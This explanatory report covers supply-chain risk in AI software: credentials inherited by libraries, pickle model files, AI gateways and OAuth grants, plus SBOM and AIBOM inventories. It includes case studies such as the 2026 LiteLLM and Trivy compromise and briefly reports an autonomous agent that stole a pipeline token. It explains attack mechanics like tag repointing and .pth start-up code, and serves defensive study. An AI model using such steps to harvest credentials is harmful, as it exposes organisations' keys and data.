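# Supply-Chain Risk in AI Software: Open-Source Components and Young Vendors with Privileged Access

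## How libraries, models and vendors come to hold a company's access

Supply-chain risk in software is the risk that an organisation is harmed by something it did not write. Nearly every modern program uses outside components, such as free libraries that volunteers maintain and services that other companies run. An attacker who cannot break into a bank directly may still be able to break into one of its suppliers and reach the bank through the supplier's next update. AI products carry the same risk but have more suppliers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners abroad, sorts what an organisation may have to source into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations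 for artificial intelligence* lists agencies from eight countries as backers of the NCSC-NZ guidance, including the US National Security Agency.

A dependency is any outside package, model, tool or service that an AI system needs to work. How much harm a bad one can do depends mostly on what it can reach, and it usually reaches things through a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter. Dependencies usually get credentials as a side effect of how software runs, and seldom because a company gave them out on purpose.

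### One request through a company assistant

Suppose a mid-sized firm has built an assistant for its staff. Someone in sales asks it what delivery dates the firm promised a customer, and tells it to schedule a call with that customer for Thursday.

The question goes first to the application code, which the firm's own developers wrote. The code runs on the firm's server under a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. That account's settings contain one credential each for the customer database, the document store and the AI gateway. The account can probably write as well as read, since the application has to save conversations.

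The firm's own code is short because an agent framework, such as LangChain, provides most of the program's functions. This library, written by outsiders, assembles the text for the model, receives the answer and calls any tools specified in it. It runs inside the same program as the firm's code, so it can use the same credentials and read or change the same records. It has no separate login that the firm could restrict.

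From there the request goes to an AI gateway, software that holds an organisation's keys for many AI providers. Applications no longer call the provider directly; the gateway forwards each request to the right model (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). The application presents a key that works only at the gateway, and the gateway replaces it with the firm's real key for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. People outside the firm usually wrote the gateway too. Whoever controls it can read every prompt, alter every reply and spend the firm's money with each provider.

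If a provider runs the model on its own servers, it receives everything in the prompt. The firm may instead download the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, and run the model on its own machine. In that case, the firm opens a file from strangers under its own account.

The model cannot answer yet, because its training data did not include the contract. It returns a request for a document search, which the framework carries out. Search software, again mostly open source, has already split the firm's documents into passages, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and stored the lists in an index. The program that built the index needed an account that could read every document anyone might ask about. The index often amounts to a second copy of those documents, and someone who can change it can change the assistant's answers.

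The assistant books Thursday's call through a scheduling vendor's product, which the employee once connected to the firm's calendar. The vendor wrote the product and runs it on its own servers, with permission to act in the employee's name. Depending on what the employee agreed to, that permission may also cover the mailbox.

By now software from at least five outside parties has handled the request, and the firm may have a contract with two of them.

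### Three forms of inherited access

Inherited access is the data and systems a dependency can reach because it runs with or stores its user's credentials. Three kinds of dependency have it: code that runs inside the user's environment, files that execute when a program loads them, and vendors that store the user's tokens.

Code libraries are the oldest of these three routes to a company's access. An operating system decides what a program may do by the account it runs under, regardless of who wrote each part, so a small package for formatting dates can read the same passwords as the payroll module in the same program. Developers install such packages from a package registry, a public site such as PyPI for Python code or npm for JavaScript code, where almost anyone can open an account and publish. Most packages need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. A package installed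 only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on npm which found that a small number of well-connected maintainer accounts can affect large parts of the registry.

Attackers used this route well before the AI boom. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, handed it to a volunteer who had offered to help. The volunteer added a dependency containing code to steal from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet whose dependencies included event-stream.

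Packages usually reach the registry through a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software (developers often call it CI/CD). A pipeline needs credentials to publish. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that pipelines hold credentials to package registries, model registries and live production systems. A hijacked pipeline also produces valid signatures, because the legitimate system built the malicious file. The best-known victim is SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had inserted a back door into its updates during the build. The company had signed the updates as usual, and some 18,000 customers had installed them. In March 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in the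 pipeline of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, to publish a malicious release to the registry.

Model files can also run code, though this is less familiar because most people think of a model as data. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which stores an object's contents along with instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file carries out those instructions, which can include any command Python can run. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models, that ran an attacker's code on any machine that loaded them. Such code has the same access as the program that loads the model, just as a malicious package would. A firm that reviews its packages but lets its data scientists download models freely therefore leaves some of the outside code it runs unreviewed.

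A vendor can hold access by storing tokens, even if none of its code runs on the customer's machines. When the employee connected the scheduling product, the calendar's provider showed a consent screen and then issued the vendor a token. This is an OAuth grant, a permission that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Its scope is what it allows, which can range from reading one calendar to reading and sending all mail. The vendor keeps the token in its database with those of its other customers, and the token works until it expires or someone revokes it. A thief who takes it can use it without the password or the code from the employee's phone.

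How much an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on its scope. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, LiteLLM had connected an experimental tool of its own to its code repositories with an OAuth token that was "not scoped down". When an attacker extracted the token in October 2026, it gave owner-level access to all of the repositories. Even a scope that sounds narrow can give an attacker enough access to do harm. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, warned the bank's software suppliers about these connections. The letter's example, quoted in Defensible Systems' *Some Thoughts Pat Opet's open letter*, is an AI calendar service with a "read only" role in corporate email. Read access is enough for most spying, and it also exposes password-reset links sent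 by email.

### How much code there is, and what a count misses

Cesarano and Monperrus set out to measure how much software an AI system depends on. They worked from a list of the jobs that software has to do, from collecting training data to serving answers and keeping logs, rather than from one company's system. They used a language model to help propose open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The final list had 48 projects, at least one for each job, each fixed at a particular released version.

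Those 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects themselves, which operators choose, contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages they pull in contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The total of 82.6 million lines overstates how much code most firms use. The stack is a composite, and it includes software for training models from scratch, which the firm with the sales assistant would never install. Of the total, 51 million lines belong to the paper's "cross-cutting substrate", such as containers, build systems and monitoring. A large web service would need much of this software with or without AI.

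The count is too low in other respects. For components written in C and C++, it includes only direct dependencies. The map of which project uses which covers only what package managers can resolve, so it omits things that a program needs only while running, such as graphics-card drivers. Model files, datasets and vendors with OAuth grants are not packages, so two of the three forms of inherited access are left out entirely. The count also doesn't measure access, so a library that draws progress bars adds as much to the total as one that handles every API key the company owns.

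The same paper names four properties that ordinary software can have, at least in principle, and that AI systems lack.

Verifiability means that an outsider can check that a file is what its maker claims. With ordinary software, the outsider can rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the published file bit by bit. With a model, two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. A matching hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, confirms only that the download is the file the publisher put up.

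Versioning means recording a working combination of parts so that it can be restored later. Package managers do this for code, but none records that a search index works only with the embedding model that produced it. Large providers offer dated versions of some hosted models, though they retire them on their own timetable, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in saying that users of a hosted model have no version selector for returning to an earlier version.

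Observability means being able to detect a change in a system's behaviour and trace it to its cause. A mismatched index in an AI assistant is harder to notice than a mismatched library, which tends to crash, because the assistant keeps giving plausible but worse answers.

Traceability is the ability to list everything a component came from and everything that came from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the set where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models trained on it, so nobody could list them all.

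Verifiability and traceability matter most for guarding against a hijacked supplier. Verifiability helps a firm spot a doctored model before loading it, and traceability helps it find out afterwards which of its systems are affected. The versioning and observability problems mainly affect quality, although a firm that cannot restore last week's configuration will also struggle to undo a compromise.

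### Why AI software concentrates access

The flaws in AI software are mostly of familiar kinds. Shifat and colleagues collected 295 security advisories (public notices of flaws in open-source packages) that appeared on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language-model components. They found no new kind of coding weakness, and the most common were well known, such as programs that run attacker-supplied text as a command. When the researchers sorted 100 of the advisories by a standard list of risks for language-model applications, supply chain was the largest category, at 44%. That figure counts flaws, not attacks, and the category is broad, covering risks from any compromised model, data, tool or dependency.

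The position of the flawed component has changed. The clearest example is the gateway, and LiteLLM is among the most popular. It began as a convenience for programmers. *An open-source library to simplify LLM completion + embedding calls*, by LiteLLM co-founder Ishaan Jaffer, describes a chatbot that needed separate blocks of about a hundred lines for different model providers, which LiteLLM replaced with a single format. Because such a program connects to every provider, it is also the obvious place to keep every provider's key. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that LiteLLM had 97 million downloads a month by October 2026. Download counts include many automated builds, so a better guide to its reach may be *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), which reports, using data from the security company Wiz, that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud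 environments.

According to a December 2025 copy of LiteLLM's security FAQ, the gateway's database stores provider keys and other credentials in encrypted form, while logs of requests and responses and cached prompts and answers are in plain text. An administrator can switch the logs off. The encryption helps if a thief copies the database, but it does little against an attacker who controls the running gateway, because the gateway has to decrypt a key each time it uses it. LiteLLM can also connect to outside tools on the company's behalf, and its documentation describes how to let it read and write keys in the company's separate secrets vaults.

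Above all of these is a master key. An administrator uses it to issue so-called virtual keys to staff and applications, each with its own limits on models and spending. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* warns that a key belonging to an administrator carries that person's management rights in full unless someone restricts it, so a single leaked key of this kind can create others. (It does not open the connected tools, which need permission of their own.)

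Without a gateway, a company with fifty AI applications scatters its provider keys across fifty configurations and has little idea where they all are. With a gateway, an administrator can limit an application's key to one model and a hundred dollars of spending, and can block it with one command if it leaks. Whether the company is safer overall depends on how well it guards the gateway, and many companies do not guard it. Shriki scanned about 3,000 internet-exposed LiteLLM installations and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key from the setup instructions or required no key.

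Assistants also concentrate access because they are useful roughly in proportion to what they can read. A payroll program needs only payroll data, but an assistant that cannot open the contracts folder can't answer questions about contracts, and employees notice that immediately. The risks of broad permissions are not visible until something goes wrong, so the pressure inside a company is mostly to grant more access.

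The makers are also young. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a class of software that appeared within about two years. According to the report, individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often install this software and expose it directly to untrusted networks. Competition for market share leads suppliers to put features ahead of security, according to the summary of Opet's letter in SC Magazine UK's *JPMorgan CISO*. LiteLLM's maker was founded in 2023. In May 2026, the directory of its early backer, Y Combinator, listed the company as having ten people and named Adobe, Twilio and Siemens among LiteLLM's users. By October the company had a director of security, who co-wrote its account of that month's attack.

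It would be hard to prove that AI products concentrate access more than single sign-on services, which already control access to systems across a large company. Opet's complaint was about online software in general. But customers buy sign-on services as security products, whereas a programmer can add an AI gateway in an afternoon for convenience. When a customer runs LiteLLM on its own servers, the ten people who make it don't need to see the customer's keys. But their code handles those keys, so anyone who can publish a release in their name can reach the keys of every customer that installs it.

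## Listing every dependency and ranking it by what it can reach

When attackers publish a malicious release of a package such as LiteLLM, a company has to find out whether it runs that package, in which version and with which keys. The attackers can use whatever they stole while the company searches, and an inventory drawn up beforehand shortens that search to minutes. No existing record covers everything, because packages, models, agent tools, OAuth grants and free services leave traces in different places, and the records in each place are incomplete.

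### Where to look, and what each record misses

The list starts with packages because software can list most of them automatically. A project's manifest names the packages its developers chose, often with a loose range of acceptable versions. The installer chooses exact versions, fetches the transitive dependencies and, with many package managers, writes the result to a lockfile. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that lockfiles from strong package managers record the exact version of everything installed, whereas the loose ranges common in Python projects lead to errors. If a project has no lockfile, the firm can install it in a clean environment and record the packages and versions installed.

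A lockfile describes one project in one language. It omits code that a developer copied in by hand and packages that someone installed directly on a server. It also omits the rest of a container image, the bundle of program, system libraries and tools that companies usually deploy. These images are often built on several older ones, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no single manifest lists everything in the result, so the firm also has to scan the finished image. Build and test tools belong on the list too, since attackers reached LiteLLM through its build pipeline.

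Models take more work to list because no installer keeps a record of them. Someone has to search servers, laptops and download caches for weight files, and the code for commands that fetch a model by name. The inventory should give each model's source page, exact revision, file format and hash, and the account that loads it. For hosted models, the firm has no weight file to inspect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that customers cannot hash the weights of closed models such as Claude or Gemini, and proposes a certificate from the provider instead. Until providers issue these certificates, the firm can record only the provider and the version name.

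An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. Many agents reach their tools through connector programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Configuration files, often on employees' own laptops, list most of these servers. The files miss tools that an agent installs during a task, and they don't change when a remote tool's operator changes what the tool does. A tool's name also doesn't show everything an agent can do with it. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) notes that a package list may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an external email without approval.

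The best record of vendors that store tokens is at the identity provider, the service staff use to log in, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra. An administrator can export a list of the outside applications that employees have connected, with the scope of each OAuth grant. The code-hosting site, the chat system and the sales database may each issue their own grants, so the firm needs an export from every one. These exports will not show API keys that employees pasted into a vendor's settings page.

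That leaves services that staff joined without buying anything. *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, an April 2026 post by Forrester analyst Alla Valente, uses the breach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, to explain why these escape notice. Attackers got in through an AI office tool from Context.ai that one employee had connected to a corporate Google account. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so the tool was in no third-party inventory and never triggered a vendor review. Many companies begin a review when purchasing receives a contract or an invoice, and a free sign-up produces neither. Forrester recommends treating any outside application as a third party if it can read company data, act as a user or connect to internal systems, whether or not the company pays for it.

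This definition is right, and it makes the list much longer. A firm with 300 employees could easily have several hundred connected applications, too many to review fully, which is one reason to rank them. To find them, the firm can check login records, which show services that staff entered with a company account. Sign-up confirmations in company mailboxes and network records of visits to known AI sites reveal others. None of these records show an employee pasting contracts into a chatbot from a personal phone. The only way to find out about that is to ask staff, preferably with a promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

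### What a bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries issued the current official guidance on contents, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm, and relationship to other components. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, which tool they used, and whether they made it before or after the software was built.

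The 2021 edition covered only top-level dependencies, while the new one covers every component, including transitive dependencies, so that recipients who don't find a flawed package on the list can conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. Where information is missing, the SBOM must show whether its author doesn't know it or is withholding it. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply SBOMs for software products from December 2027, though these need only include top-level dependencies.

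An AIBOM, or SBOM for AI, adds models and data. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AIBOM in seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. A model's entry lists its producer, version, hash, licence, training method and the earlier model it derives from. The system's entry describes how data flows between components, including the outside services the system calls, so an accurate AIBOM would at least list the model providers behind an assistant.

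Neither document has a field for the credentials a component holds or the scope of its tokens. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding a field for an AI system's degree of autonomy and acknowledged that it could help in judging the impact of a compromise, but left it out. Dutta and Moharir propose an extra layer that records tool permissions, credential scope and approval rules. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 relevant capabilities, against 1 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AIBOM. They chose the 16 capabilities themselves, so a high score is to be expected, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the official field lists. A company that wants to know what its components can reach has to add fields for credentials and permissions itself.

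### How complete the lists are in practice

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of three widely used SBOM generators with fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. All three did fairly well on the Rust projects. On JavaScript, cdxgen listed 99% of the packages, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%.

Most of the shortfall came from packages that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. Omitting development packages is the wrong default for supply-chain attacks, because build tools run near the credentials that publish releases. It is reasonable for someone who wants to know what runs on the live server. When there was no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which a hurried reader could mistake for a clean result. None of the three tools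 filled in the supplier field for any component, so a firm that wants to know who supplies its packages will have to look that up.

AI software is mostly Python, which that study did not cover. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, tested six tools on 3,287 projects in Python, Java and C/C++. On average, the tools agreed on 8% to 13% of packages, depending on the language. Some of the disagreement is probably about naming, since tools often write the same component's name differently. Still, the gaps remained when the researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions.

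Version numbers are another weak point. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically and found many with missing or inexact version numbers. A scanner that reads such an entry must either raise an alarm for every version or skip the component. This matters in a supply-chain attack because often only one or two releases of a package are malicious.

A list of components also doesn't show why each one is there. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, analysed 78,612 SBOMs from public code and found that 52.9% of the readable ones left out the relationships between components. A single automated project had produced nearly half of the files; without its files, the share was 42.3%. Some security software assumes that the main program can't reach a component if no path to it is recorded, and drops that component's flaws from the to-do list. In a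 small test with 18 SBOMs, that assumption hid 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to exploit, including Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw that sent companies worldwide searching for copies of a Java logging library. Security software should treat a missing link as "unknown" rather than as evidence that a component is out of reach.

AIBOMs are in a worse state. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 69. About 73% listed a licence and 39% listed any dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Several fields, such as intended use, were empty in every file, which looks more like a limit of the generator than an omission by every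 publisher. The scores therefore probably understate what a patient person could find on a model's page, but they do show how little a firm can get automatically.

Lockfiles and a tool that includes development packages are enough for a first inventory of code. An AIBOM generator fills in only the easy parts, so the rest still has to be completed. Both inventories go out of date with the next release, which is why CISA asks for a new SBOM with every version.

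### Ranking by reach

A complete list may run to thousands of lines, so someone has to decide which dependencies to deal with first. Forrester suggests sorting third parties by data sensitivity, identity privilege and operational dependency, and ignoring contract value. Another method, which also works for packages and models, is to score each dependency from 1 to 3 on five questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
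|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Only what it receives for its task | One sensitive store, such as a database | Several such stores, or credentials that open others |
| What can it change? | Its own output | Records in one system | Several systems or programs |
| How long does its access last? | One session or job | Days or weeks, then it expires | Until someone revokes it |
| What depends on it? | One program at most | Several programs | Most of the firm's AI applications |
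| How fast can the firm remove it? | Within an hour | Within days | A week or more |

Reach is the sum of the first two scores, and exposure is the sum of the other three. The total is reach multiplied by exposure, which ranges from 6 to 54. Multiplying them keeps a component with little reach near the bottom even if half the company uses it.

The invented firm with the sales assistant uses an AI gateway that holds the keys for every model provider, can alter every reply, and serves eleven applications that the firm would need more than a week to move. One employee has given a meeting note-taker read-only access to a work calendar and mailbox. A downloaded model predicts late deliveries each night, using a database password that never expires. Three of the firm's programs, including the assistant, draw their graphs with a free charting library.

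| Dependency | Read | Change | Duration | Dependents | Removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 × 9 = 54 |
| Charting library | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 7 = 35 |
| Downloaded model | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Meeting note-taker | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

The charting library ranks second, higher than most people would expect, because it inherits the assistant's access to the customer database and the document store. If the firm keeps the same volunteer-maintained library but moves the charting code into a separate program that receives only the figures to plot and holds no credentials, the library's scores fall to 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 10.

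The model scores 3 for duration, although its job runs for minutes, because malicious code in the file could copy the password and use it later. The note-taker scores 3 for reading because a mailbox contains password-reset links. Its low total depends on quick removal. Before the firm found the tool, it couldn't remove it, so the removal score should have been 3, which brings the total to 28 and puts the note-taker above the model. Revoking the grant also won't recover mail that the vendor has already copied.

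These scores are judgements. Changing any one of them by a point leaves the gateway first and the charting library second, but can swap the other two. Similarly, when Dutta and Moharir scored 13 agents, a second formula gave a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73), but the cut-offs between "medium" and "high" still needed human calibration. The totals are good enough for deciding what to look at first but too rough for setting a pass mark.

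The method leaves out how likely each supplier is to be compromised. A firm can check what a token allows in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to measure how likely a small vendor is to be breached. Security certifications and questionnaires give only indirect evidence.

### Why a shorter list is not enough

Even a crude assumption about likelihood is useful for seeing what the number of suppliers does. Suppose the firm has 40, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The 2% is only an illustration. Each supplier gets through the year safely with probability 0.98, so all 40 do with probability 0.98^40, or about 0.45. The chance of at least one compromise is

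1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%.

Dropping a quarter of its suppliers, leaving 30, would take the firm a lot of work, and the chance of trouble in a given year would still be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. To get that below 10% by cutting suppliers alone, the firm could keep at most five.

Now suppose that five of the 40 suppliers have wide reach, like the gateway, and the rest can touch little of value. The chance that at least one of those five is compromised is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the ten suppliers that the firm drops all come from the other 35, that chance stays the same. If the firm instead keeps all 40 and narrows the access of three of the five, the chance of a serious compromise falls to about 4%, while the chance of some compromise stays at 55%. Dropping suppliers is still worthwhile, particularly when nobody uses their tools any more, but it reduces serious risk more when the firm starts with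 those ranked highest. For suppliers the firm can't drop, the only option is to reduce their reach.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that suppliers are compromised independently. Suppliers use the same libraries, and an attacker who compromises one of those can reach many suppliers in the same week. In the extreme case, all 40 suppliers are exposed only through one shared library, which has a 2% chance of compromise in a year. The chance that any supplier is compromised that year is then 2% instead of 55%, but a compromise affects all 40 at once. The average number of compromised suppliers per year is 0.8 in both cases, but the worst year is far worse with the shared library. With independent suppliers, the chance that five or more are compromised in the same year is only about 0.1%.

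Cesarano and Monperrus found that shared infrastructure accounted for most of the transitive packages in their 48-project stack, so one bad component there can affect everything from training to live service. A package as widely used as LiteLLM is likely to be running at several of a firm's vendors as well as on the firm's own servers. Two vendors that look like alternatives to each other may therefore fail on the same day.

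For installed software, a firm can spot this by comparing SBOMs and counting how many products contain each package, even if the SBOMs omit the relationships between components. This is harder for online services, which change so often that CISA treats SBOMs for them as needing further work, and few customers receive one. The firm can still ask each vendor which AI gateway and model providers it uses, and record the answers in a new column of the inventory.

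## Admitting and updating open-source packages

A developer who adds a package usually reads its description and perhaps some of its code. When the maintainers publish a new version a few weeks later, the installer may fetch it without anyone reviewing it. Admitting a package therefore also involves deciding how to handle its later versions. The worst attacks of 2026 came through updates to packages that people already trusted.

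The simplest safeguard is to avoid using the package. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's official Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service with ordinary web requests and never installs the package. Code for calling one web service is often short enough for a firm to maintain itself. But firms should not write their own encryption libraries just to avoid a dependency, so they will still use most of their packages.

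### How a trusted package turns hostile

The simplest attack is to publish a new package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for someone to mistype. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the site comes in new packages, many with lookalike names. Some attackers now register package names that language models invent. Copying the name from the project's own website prevents most of these mistakes.

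In the other routes, the attacker takes over a package that people already use. A registry accepts a release from anyone who presents the right credential, so an attacker can publish one with a stolen publishing token. An attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account, often by phishing, can also create new tokens and lock the owner out. Attackers can also work indirectly by poisoning a build tool that many projects run in their pipelines, so that it collects any publishing credentials it finds there.

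The slowest route is to join the project. For years, one overworked volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one with a hidden back door into servers' remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it 34 days later while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. The attacker had stolen no credentials, and the signatures on the releases were genuine.

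### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began in Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build pipeline in late February and stole a privileged access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some access remained. A criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access on 19 March.

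Many projects run the Trivy scanner by naming a tag, a label that points to a particular version of its code. Whoever controls the code can point the tag to a different version. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of one Trivy component to malicious code and published a malicious release of the scanner. Builds that had requested the same tag for months then ran a program that searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials.

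LiteLLM's pipeline also ran the poisoned scanner, Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning a version, every step from testing to publishing shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries. The scanner could therefore read all of these credentials, even though it didn't need them.

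The attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. CloudSEK (2026), a threat-intelligence company, writes that LiteLLM's own build produced the malicious packages, whereas LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly. The direct upload is better supported, because FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found no matching tag or release in LiteLLM's public code for either version, and PyPI also traces the attack to an exposed publishing token.

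Both versions contained a program that gathered the credentials on the machine, including keys for cloud accounts, servers, databases and AI providers. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. It also installed a back door and, where it could, spread to other machines in the same cluster.

Version 1.82.7 ran this program only when an application loaded the gateway part of the package. In version 1.82.8, the attackers added a file ending in .pth, which made the program run whenever Python started. Python looks for .pth files in its package folder at start-up, before it runs anyone's program. These files normally list extra folders to search, but they can also contain a line of code, which Python executes. The malware therefore ran even if LiteLLM was on a machine only as a transitive dependency that no program ever loaded.

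The start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. The malware launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until machines ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes traced them to LiteLLM. If the attackers had tested their code better, the two releases would probably have stayed up for longer.

It is still unclear how long they stayed up. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI, whose staff quarantined the package, says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. A firm checking its logs should search a wide time window, and LiteLLM recommends checking everything installed up to 16:00 UTC that day.

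### Who was hit, and how many

Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without fixing a version, whether directly or through another package, was likely to get a malicious one. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Most specified only a minimum version, which allows the installer to use any newer one.

The attack didn't affect users of LiteLLM's official container image, because LiteLLM fixes the version of every package in it. The company had not done the same for the scanner in its own pipeline. Customers of its hosted service were also unaffected, as were firms that had lockfiles from before the attack and didn't regenerate them that morning.

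The only measured numbers are download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in its 46-minute window from the registry's public logs, and PyPI reports more than 119,000 over a longer window. The rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times, and some downloads come from researchers and automated copies of the registry.

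Most news reports took their figure from a reconstruction that CloudSEK published in August, a dataset linking the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. The Hacker News (2026) describes the 434,000 items as files that the attackers captured, which CloudSEK obtained from confidential sources and matched to organisations. CloudSEK warns that the totals don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised. Its "high confidence" label means that a file probably came from a certain company's systems, but doesn't indicate whether anyone used the file's contents.

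Most of those organisations were probably not LiteLLM victims. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of them (95%) showed data collection before 24 March. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not exist before that date. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the poisoned Trivy release. SecurityWeek later added SOCRadar's finding as an update to its article *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, but did not change the headline.

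The evidence is stronger in some cases. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI laboratories, said the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. According to SOCRadar, the European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage of the attack and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

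### The wider campaign

TeamPCP used each theft to prepare the next. Its malware stole credentials from developers, some of whom maintained tools that other developers used, and the group then used those credentials to publish malicious versions of the tools. Datadog Security Labs traced a sequence of attacks that spanned nine days in March. After compromising Trivy, the group released a worm that automatically republished dozens of npm packages. It then compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, followed by LiteLLM and, on 27 March, the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone-services company.

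On 11 May another wave put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them Mistral's (version 2.4.6). According to LiteLLM, the malware in Mistral's package ran when a program loaded it. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the source code of TeamPCP's worm appeared online the same month. The group then offered $1,000 to whoever used the worm to carry out the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the compromised packages.

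On 26 August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were "principal participants" in the TeamPCP hacking group. The men face 14 charges between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police estimate that more than 1,000 organisations were potentially compromised and over 500,000 credentials were stolen in the whole campaign, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*.

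The arrests are unlikely to end attacks of this kind. A Google analyst quoted by Krebs describes TeamPCP as a loose community of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang. The worm's code is public, and stolen credentials still work until their owners replace them.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table shows how the usual safeguards apply to two very different attacks. The malicious LiteLLM releases were crude and fast, while the XZ Utils back door took years.

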